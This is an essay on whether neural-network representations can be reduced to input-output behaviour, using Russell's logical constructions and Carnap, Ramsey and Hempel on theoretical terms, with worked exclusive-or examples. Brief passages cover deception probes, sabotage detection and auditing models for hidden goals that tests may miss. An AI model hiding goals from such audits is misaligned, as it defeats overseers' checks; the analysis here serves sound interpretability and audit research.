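# Whether internal representations in neural networks can be reduced to observable behaviour

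## Internal representations, observable behaviour and three kinds of reduction

An internal representation is a state inside a neural network that researchers take to stand for something, such as a position on a game board, the truth of a sentence or a goal. Researchers can observe a model's answers directly, but they have to infer its representations, either from those answers or from the numbers inside the network. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed replacing inferred entities (things whose existence we conclude from what we observe) with logical constructions, which are substitutes defined from things already known that preserve the truths the entities were needed for. For neural networks, the same proposal would turn every statement about a representation into a statement about inputs and outputs. Whether this can succeed depends on what counts as "behaviour" and what "reduce"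 requires, and people use both words in several senses.

### Inside a network

A neural network consists of small computing units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so it would output 0.87 here. The function's output is the unit's activation for that input. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

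Hidden units are those that pass their activations on to other units and not to the user. Nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit will respond to. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the examples, and researchers have to find out afterwards what the hidden units ended up doing. (They also disagree about whether a state must merely carry information to count as a representation, or must also be usable, or must actually drive the output; Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the existing views along these lines.)

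Researchers have two main tools for finding out what a network represents. One is the probe, a simple model that predicts a property from the network's activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage by language models, describes the linear probe as the best-studied kind. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at a single layer and a single token (a word or piece of a word) and converts it into a probability. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes how to make one for deception. The experimenters present the same factual statement as the model's own response twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and train the probe to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. They leave out its last five tokens, because otherwise the probe could learn to detect whether the finished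 sentence is true.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing an internal state and recording what happens to the output. Interventions also help them look for circuits, small sets of components that carry out a task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measures how good a circuit is by how often it gives the same answer as the full network.

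Both tools need white-box access, meaning access to the weights and activations. With black-box access, a person can only choose inputs and read outputs.

### Three grades of behaviour

The least complete record of behaviour is a finite sample of answers, which is all that any test produces. A far more complete record is the whole input-output function on a stated domain, which gives the output for every input of some kind, including those that nobody will ever try. No one can write this function down for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 inputs of length ten, and real prompts run to thousands of tokens. This is one reason Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, think that queries alone cannot give a complete understanding of a system.

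Output probabilities add another kind of detail. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 give the fifth option a probability of 0.74. Lowering its score from 3.2 to 2.2 reduces that probability to 0.51, but the fifth option remains the most probable. An observer can therefore distinguish the two cases from the probabilities but not from the top answer alone.

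Probabilities are a borderline case of behaviour. Casper and colleagues class access to them as "grey-box", along with partial access to activations, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, also separates them from plain black-box access. But if a service picks its answers at random according to the probabilities, an outsider can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. About 1,900 repetitions would estimate that 0.74 with a standard error of one percentage point, though a token with a probability of one in a million would probably never turn up in that many.

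### Two networks for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two bits, a and b, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind cannot compute it, which is why it became the standard exercise for networks with hidden units. Here are two solutions:

Network A: relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

Network B: relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1)

Network A follows the recipe "a and not b, or else b and not a", which also appears in the University of Washington's lecture slides *Neural Networks*. Network B is Jurafsky and Martin's solution without a final relu that makes no difference for inputs between 0 and 1. The table gives the values of each network's two hidden units, then its output when an experimenter holds the second hidden unit at zero.

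| Input (a, b) | Output of A and of B | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B | A, second unit held at 0 | B, second unit held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 2 |

A and B give the same outputs on all four inputs, but their hidden units respond differently. In A, one unit means "only a" and the other "only b". In B, one unit gives the number of bits that are on, and the other responds only when both are. Jurafsky and Martin point out that B's hidden layer merges the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) into one point, so no probe could recover from that layer which of the two bits was on. A's hidden layer merges (0, 0) and (1, 1) instead. The statement "some hidden unit signals that both bits are on" is therefore true of B and false of A, but the four outputs don't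 reflect this difference. Removing each network's second hidden unit reveals it, because A then computes "only a" while B outputs the number of bits that are on.

Networks A and B can differ when their inputs are not bits. At a = b = 0.5, for example, A gives 0 and B gives 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, A computes the distance between a and b, while B's output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then falls. The two networks agree along all four edges of the square of possible inputs but nowhere inside it, where the gap between their outputs is twice the distance to the nearest edge. A tester could try infinitely many inputs along the edges and never see a difference. Whether A and B have the same behaviour therefore depends on which inputs count.

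Enlarging the domain does not always distinguish networks that work differently inside. A network C that computes 1 − relu(1 − a − b) − relu(a + b − 1) matches B on the entire square, but none of its units gives the count, and its first unit responds most strongly when both bits are off. The outputs of C and B differ when a + b is negative, so a larger domain can distinguish them. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) contains a pair of networks that no domain can distinguish. Both take one number x and have hidden units with the values relu(x) and relu(2x). The first network adds these with weights 1 and 1, the second with weights 1.5 and 0.75, and both output 3·relu(x) for every x. Their activations are also identical, so probes cannot distinguish them either. An intervention can, because if the first hidden unit is set to zero and x is positive, the first network outputs 2x and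 the second 1.5x.

Networks with more than two hidden units have this freedom too. In networks without the relu step, one can multiply the hidden values by any invertible matrix and have the next layer reverse the change. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) used this kind of freedom in *Not all solutions are created equal* to arrange the hidden values for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task perfectly.

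Some of these differences don't matter. Swapping the two units of A changes the list of weights but nothing of interest. Researchers therefore call a network's internals identifiable when they can be recovered from the available data up to a stated set of harmless changes, such as reordering the units. Researchers have to choose which changes to count as harmless. No reordering turns B into C, but on the square a weighted sum of C's units plus a constant gives the count exactly, so a linear probe would find "how many bits are on" in both. Someone who considers linear remixing harmless will say that B and C contain the same representation.

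### Three kinds of reduction

Definitional reduction is the strictest of the three kinds. It holds if one can translate every statement about a network's internals into statements about its behaviour. For example, "the network has a unit that counts the bits" would be shorthand for a statement about the network's answers.

Determination is a weaker claim, that behaviour fixes the internals, so two systems with the same behaviour cannot differ inside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* says that B-properties determine A-properties if sameness in B implies sameness in A. It is uncontroversial that a network's internals determine its behaviour, since the weights fix the output function, just as a sorting procedure fixes which list comes out. But *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) points out that several quite different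 procedures sort a list, so you cannot infer the procedure from the result.

Predictive dispensability concerns usefulness and not meaning. Internals are dispensable in this sense if knowing them adds nothing to predicting behaviour once the available behaviour is known:

P(next output | behaviour so far, internals) = P(next output | behaviour so far)

For a fixed grade of behaviour, each of these kinds of reduction implies the next. If internals can be fully translated into behaviour, then behaviour determines them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that reduction requires this much. If behaviour determines the internals, then with unlimited time you could work out from behaviour anything you would learn from the internals, so they are dispensable for prediction. An experiment in which internals improve predictions beyond everything that the known behaviour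 implies therefore counts against both determination by that behaviour and definition in terms of it.

None of the converses holds. For example, internal representations can be dispensable for predicting behaviour without being determined by it. If only bits count as inputs, a four-line table predicts everything that A or B will ever do, and looking inside the network adds nothing to the prediction. But the table doesn't determine which of the two networks is producing the behaviour.

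Behaviour can determine internals without defining them. Suppose a manufacturer ships only networks A and B. A customer can tell which one has arrived by testing the input (0.5, 0.5), so within this stock, behaviour on the square determines the internals. But "has a counting unit" does not mean "gives 1 at (0.5, 0.5)". If the manufacturer starts to ship network C, the test stops working, although the meaning of "counting unit" has not changed. A philosopher might object that determination never held here, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as covering possible cases and not just existing ones. That objection is fair, so any claim of determination needs to state whether it covers all possible networks, those of a certain architecture, or those that ordinary training produces.

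Conflating different grades of behaviour causes a different confusion. In the earlier example of the manufacturer with two products, a customer may have seen only the four answers on bits. The whole function on the square would determine the internals, but the customer doesn't have it. Those four answers don't determine the output at (0.5, 0.5), so the customer would have to inspect the weights to work it out. Even if behaviour determines internals in principle, the internals can still be very useful to someone with a finite sample.

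### The auditor's problem

An audit here is an investigation of whether a model has some hidden property. The claim "this model has a hidden goal" may describe something beyond the model's outputs, or only the outputs themselves.

If internal representations can be reduced to observable behaviour, then a hidden goal is a pattern in what the model would do across all inputs, including rare ones that no test has covered. On this view, black-box testing gathers the right kind of evidence but too little of it, and access to the internals is at most a faster way to find the inputs that reveal the goal. This view has some merit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists among the strengths of black-box audits that they do not depend on how a system works inside and that their results reflect how it would behave in practice.

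If a claim about a network's internal representations says more than any claim about its behaviour, even an auditor with unlimited queries could fail to settle it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) take this view in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. When an audit looks for a hidden mechanism behind harmless behaviour, they regard its claims as claims about causes inside the system, for which outputs are weak evidence. Casper and colleagues add the practical worry that developers who know the tests can change a model's answers on the test cases without fixing the faulty reasoning behind them.

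It is hard to dispute that a goal harms nobody if it never affects the output on any possible input. But auditors never have the complete function, and a model in use will receive inputs that resemble (0.5, 0.5) more than they resemble the test set. Owners also keep changing their models after the audit. Two networks that match on every input can diverge once someone retrains them or removes a part, as the pair that computes 3·relu(x) does when it loses a unit. A defender of reduction can reply that responses to such changes are also behaviour, and widen the definition to include them. An auditor with black-box access can then no longer observe everything that the definition counts as behaviour.

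## Russell's programme: replacing inferred entities with logical constructions

The plan to define a network's representations in terms of its behaviour follows a method that Russell devised for mathematics and physics. In *The Relation of Sense-Data to Physics*, Russell (1914) held that observation tells us only about sense-data, meaning the colour patches, noises, tastes and so on that a person is directly aware of, and their relations in space and time. Physics is about molecules and electrons, which have no colour and make no noise. To test a theory of electrons, we need to know which sense-data go with which electrons. We normally learn that two things go together by observing them together, but here we can observe only the sense-data.

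Russell saw two ways to connect sense-data with the objects of physics. We could assume that our sense-data have external causes and that we can infer something about those causes from their effects. He accepted that some such assumption might be unavoidable, but thought that physics would stop being empirical to the extent that it relied on one. Or we could define the objects of physics as functions of sense-data. Physicists usually go in the opposite direction, saying that when waves of a certain kind reach the eye, we see a certain colour. But we inferred the waves from the colours in the first place. Russell therefore compared the task to solving equations. Physics gives sense-data in terms of physical objects, and we have to solve for physical objects in terms of sense-data.

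### The maxim and the reasoning behind it

Russell's rule for such cases was "Wherever possible, logical constructions are to be substituted for inferred entities." He reworded it in his essay *Logical Atomism* (1924) as "Wherever possible, substitute constructions out of known entities for inferences to unknown entities." The later wording makes it clearer that the constructions must be built from things we already know about.

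In 1924 Russell also wrote that "neat" logical properties mark an entity as a good candidate for replacement by a logical construction. Matter, as traditionally conceived, has two such properties: no two pieces can be in the same place at the same time, and no piece can be in two places at once. Russell doubted that anyone had learned this from watching billiard balls, because it seemed to him too exact for that and more like a logical necessity. He held that entities with such neat properties are always inferred, and that we can often replace them with structures built from things that lack those properties. The structure has the neat properties because of how we define it. If every statement about the supposed entity remains true when we take it to be about the structure, we can keep believing the statements without inferring the entity.

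Replacing inferred entities with logical constructions lowers the risk of error. In his 1918 lectures *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell imagined a physics with ten entities and ten premises, and someone who finds a way to manage with five of each. If the original ten premises were all true, so are the remaining five, but the five could be true even if some of the others were false. If each premise independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 60% for ten premises and 77% for five. This argument supports no longer asserting that the discarded entities exist, but it doesn't support denying that they exist, which would be a further claim that could also be wrong.

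### Numbers

In each case, Russell takes the statements that are supposedly about the inferred entity and identifies the properties it must have for them to be true. He then uses logic to construct something with those properties from less doubtful materials, and reinterprets the statements as being about this construction.

Russell first did this in 1901 with numbers, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constructions* this was the model for everything that followed. We can know that two collections have equally many members without counting them. If every cup stands on its own saucer and no saucer is empty, there are as many cups as saucers. Such collections are equinumerous, which means that some relation pairs off their members one to one. It is tempting to conclude that equinumerous collections share some further thing, their number. Russell objected that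 the existence of this further thing would always remain in doubt. He defined the number of a collection as the class of all collections equinumerous with it, so the number 2 is the class of all couples. (The definition is not circular, because one can explain "one to one" using only the logical notions of existence and identity.)

Let N(a) be the class of all collections equinumerous with a. This class can serve as the number of a if N(a) = N(b) exactly when a and b are equinumerous. If N(a) = N(b), then a, which belongs to N(a), also belongs to N(b), so a and b are equinumerous. Conversely, if a and b are equinumerous, any collection equinumerous with one is equinumerous with the other, so N(a) and N(b) have the same members and are the same class.

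The laws of arithmetic also need proofs. The mathematician Giuseppe Peano had listed five axioms for the natural numbers, one of which is that 0 is not the successor of any number. Peano had to assume this, but Russell could prove it from his definitions. He defined 0 as the class whose only member is the empty collection, and the successor of a number as the class of collections formed by adding one new thing to a collection with that number. Every collection in a successor therefore has at least one member, so the empty collection is not among them, and 0 is not a successor.

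The same definition works for any relation that behaves like equality. In the 1924 essay, Russell used the example of equally long rods. Every statement about "the length of rod x" keeps its truth value if we replace the phrase with "membership of the group of rods as long as x", so these statements don't require the shared quality of length that we naturally suppose the rods have.

### Descriptions

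With numbers, Russell could name an object (a class) that "2" stands for. His theory of definite descriptions, from 1905, does not provide an object at all. A definite description is a phrase such as "the present King of France" or "the even prime". Russell translated "The F is H" as "There is exactly one F, and it is H", or in symbols:

∃x [∀y (Fy ↔ y = x) & Hx]

This formula means that there is an x such that any y is F just when y is x, and x is H. It translates the whole sentence, but no part of it translates "the F". Logicians call this a contextual definition, because it is a rule for removing an expression from the sentences that contain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The average family has 2.2 children", which means that the number of children divided by the number of families is 2.2. The sentence doesn't refer to an actual family that is the average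 one.

Russell wanted the theory of descriptions because of sentences like "The present King of France does not exist". If the phrase "the present King of France" had to stand for something, there would have to be a king of whom we say that he does not exist. Under Russell's translation, the sentence means only that it is not the case that exactly one thing is now King of France, which is true. "The present King of France is bald" is false under the same theory. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1950 that this second sentence should be neither true nor false, since there is no king for it to be about. His objection was a fair one to raise, because we judge a construction by its logical consequences.

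In *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13), Whitehead and Russell later applied contextual definition to classes too. They replaced a statement about the class of Fs with the statement that some property, true of exactly the same things as F, has the feature in question. Numbers, as classes of classes, then also no longer count as things that exist.

### Instants and material things

The physical cases are harder because the materials come from experience. Mathematical physics uses instants, which have no duration, but we experience only events that last for a while. Some of these events overlap, and some wholly precede others. Following a suggestion of Whitehead's, Russell defined an instant as a group of events in which any two overlap and which includes every event that overlaps them all. An event happens at an instant if it belongs to that group. One instant is before another if some event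 in the first group wholly precedes some event in the second.

Suppose a kettle finishes boiling before a phone rings, while a radio plays throughout. There are two groups of the required kind, the kettle with the radio and the radio with the phone, so this small world has two instants. The kettle's instant comes first, and the radio plays at both. Physicists traditionally described time as having a further instant between any two. This would require far more events, arranged in the right way. The existence of such events was the last of six assumptions about events that Russell listed for his construction, and he considered it an empirical question. He wrote in 1924 that if quantum theory turned out to require time and space to come in discrete steps, the same logic could be used equally well to construct them.

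Russell constructed material things from their appearances. A table looks rectangular to one person, while to another it seems to have two acute angles and two obtuse ones. Because there is no more reason to identify the table with one appearance than with another, people came to think of it as something underneath them all. Russell identified it with the whole class of its appearances, including any from places where nobody is looking. He called appearances in general "sensibilia", whether or not anyone perceives them. A sensibile becomes a sense-datum when somebody is aware of it, as a man becomes a husband when he marries.

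Russell also had to construct the table's position, since each observer's appearances are in that observer's own private space. For a penny, he arranged all the viewpoints from which it looks circular in a line, ordered by how big it looks. Other series of viewpoints give other lines. Each line stops where the penny would touch the eye, but if we imagine the lines continuing, they all meet at a single viewpoint. Russell defined this viewpoint as the place where the penny is.

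Things must also persist through time, so Russell added that a series of appearances counts as one physical thing only if it obeys the laws of physics. Gradual change is not enough, because one can pass by imperceptible steps from any drop of water in the sea to any other. The neat properties of matter then follow from the definitions. In 1924 he described a piece of matter, roughly, as everything that happens along a certain track through space and time. Two pieces of matter cannot be in the same place at once because we draw the tracks so that they never cross. It is still an empirical fact that drawing them this way is useful.

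### Theft and honest toil

A successful construction needs materials we know exist, definitions of the old terms using only those materials, and a proof that the old truths follow from the definitions. The proof takes most of the work. In 1919 Russell remarked that "postulating" what we want instead has the advantages of "theft over honest toil".

Russell's treatment of irrational numbers shows how a logical construction can replace an inferred entity. No ratio of whole numbers has a square of exactly 2, although the squares of some ratios come as close to 2 as we like. Mathematicians used to postulate an irrational number whose square is 2. Russell objected that postulating such a number does not guarantee that it exists. He defined √2 as the class of all positive ratios whose squares are less than 2. The product of two such classes is the class of all products of a member of one and a member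 of the other. √2 times √2 is then the class of all positive ratios less than 2, which is what Russell meant by the real number 2. The square of √2 is therefore still 2, and the proof uses only ratios and classes of ratios.

Replacing inferred entities with logical constructions does not remove the need for assumptions. Peano's third axiom was that no two numbers have the same successor. If the universe contained only ten objects, no collection would have eleven or twelve members, so the numbers 11 and 12 would both be the empty class. The numbers 10 and 11 would then have the same successor. To prove the axiom, Russell had to assume that there are infinitely many things, and he admitted that he knew of no conclusive reason to believe this. The construction of instants likewise needs six assumptions about events. In both cases, the construction replaces an assumption about the supposed entities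 with one about the things they are constructed from. This is an improvement only if we can better judge the new assumption than the old one.

### Whether constructed things are fictions

Russell often called constructed things "logical fictions", a phrase that resembles Jeremy Bentham's "legal fictions". The law treats a company as a person, but a lawyer can translate statements about the company into statements about real people and their legal relations. In the 1918 lectures, Russell said that numbers, desks and people were all fictions of this kind. The word "fictions" suggests that they do not exist, but in the same lecture he insisted that he was "not denying the existence of anything" and only declined to affirm what he had no evidence for. He thought that a desk might have a permanent substance underneath its appearances, but that we could never know about it and physics did not need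 it.

A construction can even give a word an object to refer to. If numbers are classes of collections, the number 2 exists, provided that classes do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell used most of his constructions mainly to prove statements that people would otherwise have had to assume, and getting rid of unwanted objects was at most a secondary aim.

Stebbing (1931), in *A Modern Introduction to Logic*, also tried to correct this impression. She explained that calling a table a logical construction is a claim about how sentences containing the word "table" relate to the facts, and does not mean that the table is imaginary. She compared such sentences to "The Council have elected A as Chairman", which is a statement about each of the members but does not mean that each of them elected A. One could replace it with statements about what each member did, none containing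 a word that means quite what "elected" means in the original. The council's action is a construction out of facts about its members, but this does not make the election imaginary.

### Difficulties

The most awkward problem for Russell's construction of matter is that it relies on unperceived appearances, which he openly admitted are themselves inferred. A complete application of his method would use only one person's sense-data, because we know other people's only by inference. He wrote that putting physics on this solipsistic basis would give him "the greatest satisfaction", but he suspected that most readers had too much human affection to share the wish. He therefore allowed himself to infer two kinds of entity, other people's sense-data and the sensibilia that nobody perceives.

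Russell defended inferring unseen appearances, which he called sensibilia, on the grounds that inferred things should resemble the things we know wherever possible. An unseen appearance of a table is at least similar to a seen one, while an unknowable substance is similar to nothing in experience. He also described sensibilia as "hypothetical scaffolding" that might be removed when the building was finished, and hoped that a thing's history could serve some of the same purposes. This defence makes the inference seem a smaller step, but it weakens the argument that constructions reduce the risk of error. Five premises are safer than ten when they are five of the same ten. Replacing one underlying table with an enormous number of appearances that nobody has ever had introduces premises that were not among the old ones, so it is no longer obvious that the total risk has gone down.

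Stebbing thought Russell was wrong to contrast constructions with inferred entities, because this made a table the conclusion of a risky inference, and he then looked for a way to avoid the risk. She saw no serious doubt that there are tables, and thought the difficulty was to find the correct analysis of sentences about them. She was more willing to see points and matter as constructions, since one can regard "matter" as a convenient expression that scientists define for physics. Her version of the method is useful even when nobody doubts that the thing in question exists, as with the council. But it does not answer Russell's original question of how observation could support statements about things that nobody observes.

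Beck (1950), in *Constructions and Inferred Entities*, pointed out that Russell had defined neither "construction" nor "inferred entity", and that many later writers used "construct" for what Russell had called an inferred entity. This confusion is fairly easy to repair, since anyone can stipulate a definition, and Beck notes that the philosopher Ernest Nagel had supplied one for "logical construction". Beck also reports another of Stebbing's objections, that the two categories don't cover everything. She held that a pen is a construction in the sense that we cannot point directly at it in experience, but that it need not therefore be a fiction or something inferred. The categories can also overlap, because Russell's table is a construction that has inferred appearances among its materials.

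A different problem arises when several constructions work equally well. An ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ is a pair whose order matters, such as the coordinates of a point. Mathematicians require only that if ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨z, w⟩, then x = z and y = w. Norbert Wiener met this requirement in 1914 by identifying ⟨x, y⟩ with the set {{x}, {y, Λ}}, where Λ is the empty set. Kazimierz Kuratowski later used {{x}, {x, y}}. These definitions cannot both state what ordered pairs really are, because they can give the same pair different members. For example, {1, 2} is a member of ⟨1, 2⟩ under Kuratowski's definition but not under Wiener's.

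The American philosopher W. V. Quine did not think that this mattered. In *Word and Object* (1960) he used the ordered pair as his model of "explication", his term for clarifying a troublesome notion by deciding what we need it for and choosing any object that meets the need. He called the remaining differences between such objects "don't-cares", since our ordinary notion of a pair doesn't settle them. Quine rejected the demand that the object also capture the essence of what is ordered about a pair, which a set might be said to miss because it has no order. It is hard to think of any mathematics that suffers as a result.

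Rival constructions are harmless only if they agree on every question whose answer we want to keep, so they are more worrying for physical things than for ordered pairs. No one cares whether {1, 2} belongs to an ordered pair, but people do want to know whether the coin on the table is the one they put there yesterday. On Russell's definition, two appearances definitely belong to the same thing only if there is just one way of grouping appearances into things that obey the laws of physics. He conceded that it would be "very difficult to prove" that there is only one, and assumed it. He also thought that even a complete history of the world would leave it partly arbitrary which motions take place in it.

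### Carnap's *Aufbau* and Russell's return to inference

Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, used Russell's maxim as the motto of *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), usually called the *Aufbau*. He set out to construct the physical world from "elementary experiences", and Nelson Goodman continued the project in 1951. Historians disagree about how much of Carnap's project came from Russell. Michael Friedman and Alan Richardson argue that it owed much more to questions in the Kantian tradition about how we constitute the objects of experience, while Christopher Pincock defends the importance of Russell's attempt to reconstruct scientific knowledge.

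In 1912 Russell treated matter as a hypothesis that explains our experiences, and in 1914 he replaced the hypothesis with a construction. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), on the reading of William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman, he went back to inferring the causes of sense-data, but inferred less about them. On this view, I can't learn what a table is like in itself from the colour of a patch in my visual field, but the order of my experiences in time, and which patches lie between which others, give some indication of how the causes are arranged. We can therefore know only the structure of the material world. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this leaves almost nothing to know, since any large enough collection of things has relations that form whatever structure we like. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell later attributed the plan to build unperceived things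 entirely out of perceived ones to his "first enthusiasm". His retreat concerned matter and did not affect his definitions of numbers.

### The test for a proposed construction

Anyone who proposes a construction has to specify its base, meaning the things they take as known, and which truths the construction must preserve.

The choice of base and the choice of which sentences to preserve depend on each other. Suppose the base is one person's actual sense-data, and we want to preserve the sentence "The table was still there when the room was empty". No sense-data of the table existed at the time, so it is unclear what the sentence could be about. Russell could keep the sentence by adding unperceived appearances to the base, but then the base contained inferred things. Someone willing to give up the sentence, or to replace it with a prediction about what a person would see on entering the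 room, does not need the unperceived appearances. Russell and Strawson's dispute over whether "The present King of France is bald" is false was likewise about what to preserve.

The second question also presupposes that there are truths worth preserving. In 1924 Russell warned that his method needs "some fairly reliable body of propositions", because otherwise the logician does not know what to construct. Even in physics, the entities to be constructed had recently changed from points in space to "event-particles", which have neither size nor duration. Because psychology was much less advanced, he concluded that any constructions in it would have to be "purely provisional".

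## Eliminating theoretical terms from science: Carnap, Ramsey, Craig and their critics

Russell's maxim left open how much of a working science one could rebuild this way. Later philosophers asked whether scientists could replace theoretical terms with observational ones. Theoretical terms, such as "electron" and "gene", refer to things that nobody perceives directly, while observational terms, such as "blue" and "floats", are ones people can apply by looking. If we treat a network's inputs and outputs as the observations, then "representation" and "goal" are theoretical terms, and the same arguments apply to them.

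Sometimes a theoretical term is easy to replace with observable ones. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, starts from the crude rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. The rule has exceptions, because some wood sinks and a hollow iron ball can float. A better law is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, which is its weight divided by its volume, is lower than the liquid's. If we count weight and volume as observable and, for the sake of the example, specific gravity as theoretical, we can write "weight divided by volume" wherever the theoretical term occurs, and the law works just as well.

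### Explicit definition and the untested case

Solubility looks just as simple. We might define a soluble thing as one that dissolves if it goes into water:

x is soluble ↔ (x goes into water → x dissolves)

The arrow in the definition causes a problem because, in standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. A copper coin that never touches water therefore counts as soluble. It also counts as insoluble, if we define that as "if it goes into water, it does not dissolve".

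Psychologists ran into the same problem. Edward Tolman and two colleagues wrote in 1946 that a rat expects food at a location if it passes a test. The experimenters train a hungry rat on one path, then block that path and see whether the rat takes another path that points to the location. Hempel points out that if this were an explicit definition, every rat outside the experiment would expect food there, whatever it did. Tolman's group avoided this result by adding that a rat that fails the test does not expect food. If we defined a language model's goals this way, an untested model would have every goal.

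A natural repair is to define a soluble thing as one that would dissolve if it were in water. In 1958 Hempel thought the causal necessity behind this "would" was too unclear to be promising. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis later worked out exact logics for such conditionals, which weakens his objection. But nobody observes what a coin would do in water it never enters. The repaired definition refers to the whole input-output function, and an observer only ever has a sample of it.

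### Reduction sentences

Carnap had relied on explicit definitions in the *Aufbau*, but Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, settled for less. He introduced reduction sentences, which specify what a term means only for things that undergo a test. The simplest kind has this form:

Q1 → (Q2 ↔ Q3)

For solubility, this becomes "If x goes into water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves." The sentence is true of the dry coin because its first part is false, but nothing follows about whether the coin is soluble. This avoids the absurd result, but it also means we can't eliminate the word "soluble", since no observational sentence can replace "This dry coin is soluble."

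Scientists can narrow the gap by adding more tests. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, give the example of electric current, which deposits silver from a solution and also deflects a magnetic needle. Simplified to yes-or-no tests, the two reduction sentences would be:

- If a wire is connected to a silver bath, it carries a current if and only if silver appears.
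- If a needle is next to a wire, the wire carries a current if and only if the needle moves.

Together, the two reduction sentences imply that if silver appears in a bath connected to a wire, a needle next to that wire will move. An experiment could contradict this prediction, but it couldn't contradict a definition that merely introduces an abbreviation. The reduction sentences partly fix the meaning of "current" and partly make a claim about wires.

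By 1956 Carnap thought that reduction sentences were too strict for most theoretical terms. With a reduction sentence, one failed test proves that the property is absent. But real tests assume that nothing is interfering, and a magnetic storm can move a magnetic needle beside a wire that carries no current. He concluded that observations usually make statements with terms like "mass" more or less probable without settling them.

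None of this proves that explicit definitions are impossible, and Hempel shows how far they can go. On his definition, two points are 25 centimetres apart if four rigid segments of equal length together match the standard metre bar and one of them fits exactly between the points. He extends this to irrational lengths by using infinite sequences of points, much as Russell had constructed √2 from ratios. But measurements with marks on physical rods give only rational lengths. Euclidean geometry requires the diagonal of a square with sides of 100 centimetres to have an irrational length, so anyone who defined "length" solely by such measurements would have to reject the geometry that physicists use.

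The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite argued that definitions also prevent theories from growing. If "temperature" means the reading on a mercury thermometer, nothing hotter than the boiling point of mercury has a temperature, and a physicist who switches to another thermometer changes the meaning of the word. Hempel replied that changing a definition when a theory expands is not illogical. But he agreed that scientists don't think of their criteria as definitions. They take the reading to be a symptom of something that exists independently of it and may have other symptoms, which gives them a reason to look for more.

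### The Ramsey sentence

In 1929 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to remove theoretical terms without defining them. Consider a small theory about an outbreak of fever in a village:

- Everyone who drank from the well carries the germ.
- Everyone who carries the germ gets a fever.

Villagers can observe who drank and who has a fever, but not who carries the germ. With W for "drank from the well", G for "carries the germ" and F for "gets a fever", the theory is:

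∀x (Wx → Gx) & ∀x (Gx → Fx)

To obtain the Ramsey sentence, we replace the theoretical term G with a variable X and put "there is an X such that" in front:

∃X [∀x (Wx → Xx) & ∀x (Xx → Fx)]

In words, there is some property that everyone who drank from the well has, and everyone who has it gets a fever. The term "germ" has disappeared, but the claim that something plays the germ's role remains. Ramsey compared a theory to a story that begins "Once upon a time" and whose later sentences have no complete meaning outside the story.

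The original theory and its Ramsey sentence both imply that everyone who drank gets a fever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) gives the general result that a theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observational consequences. No experiment could therefore refute one without refuting the other.

Hempel objected that the Ramsey sentence avoids reference to theoretical entities "only in letter", because it replaces their names but still implies that something unobserved exists. Ramsey had not claimed otherwise, and his sentence suits someone who accepts that unobserved things exist but thinks that we know them only by their roles.

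Trouble starts with statements about particular cases. Suppose that ten villagers drank from the well and all ten have a fever, as do Ben and Cara, who didn't drink. The class of people who have X must then include the ten drinkers and no one without a fever. Four classes meet this condition: the ten alone, the ten with Ben, the ten with Cara, and all twelve. So it is true both that some property plays the role and Ben has it, and that some property plays the role and Ben lacks it. But Ben can't both carry the germ and not carry it, so we can't translate "Ben carries the germ" just by adding "Ben has X" to the Ramsey sentence.

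Carnap tried to bring the theoretical terms back by adding a sentence, now called the Carnap sentence, which says that if the Ramsey sentence is true, so is the original theory. Together the two sentences imply the theory. Carnap regarded the Ramsey sentence as the theory's factual content and the Carnap sentence as the part that gives the terms their meaning. He accepted that this meaning would be incomplete. In the village example, it does not settle which of the four classes "carries the germ" refers to.

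### Craig's theorem

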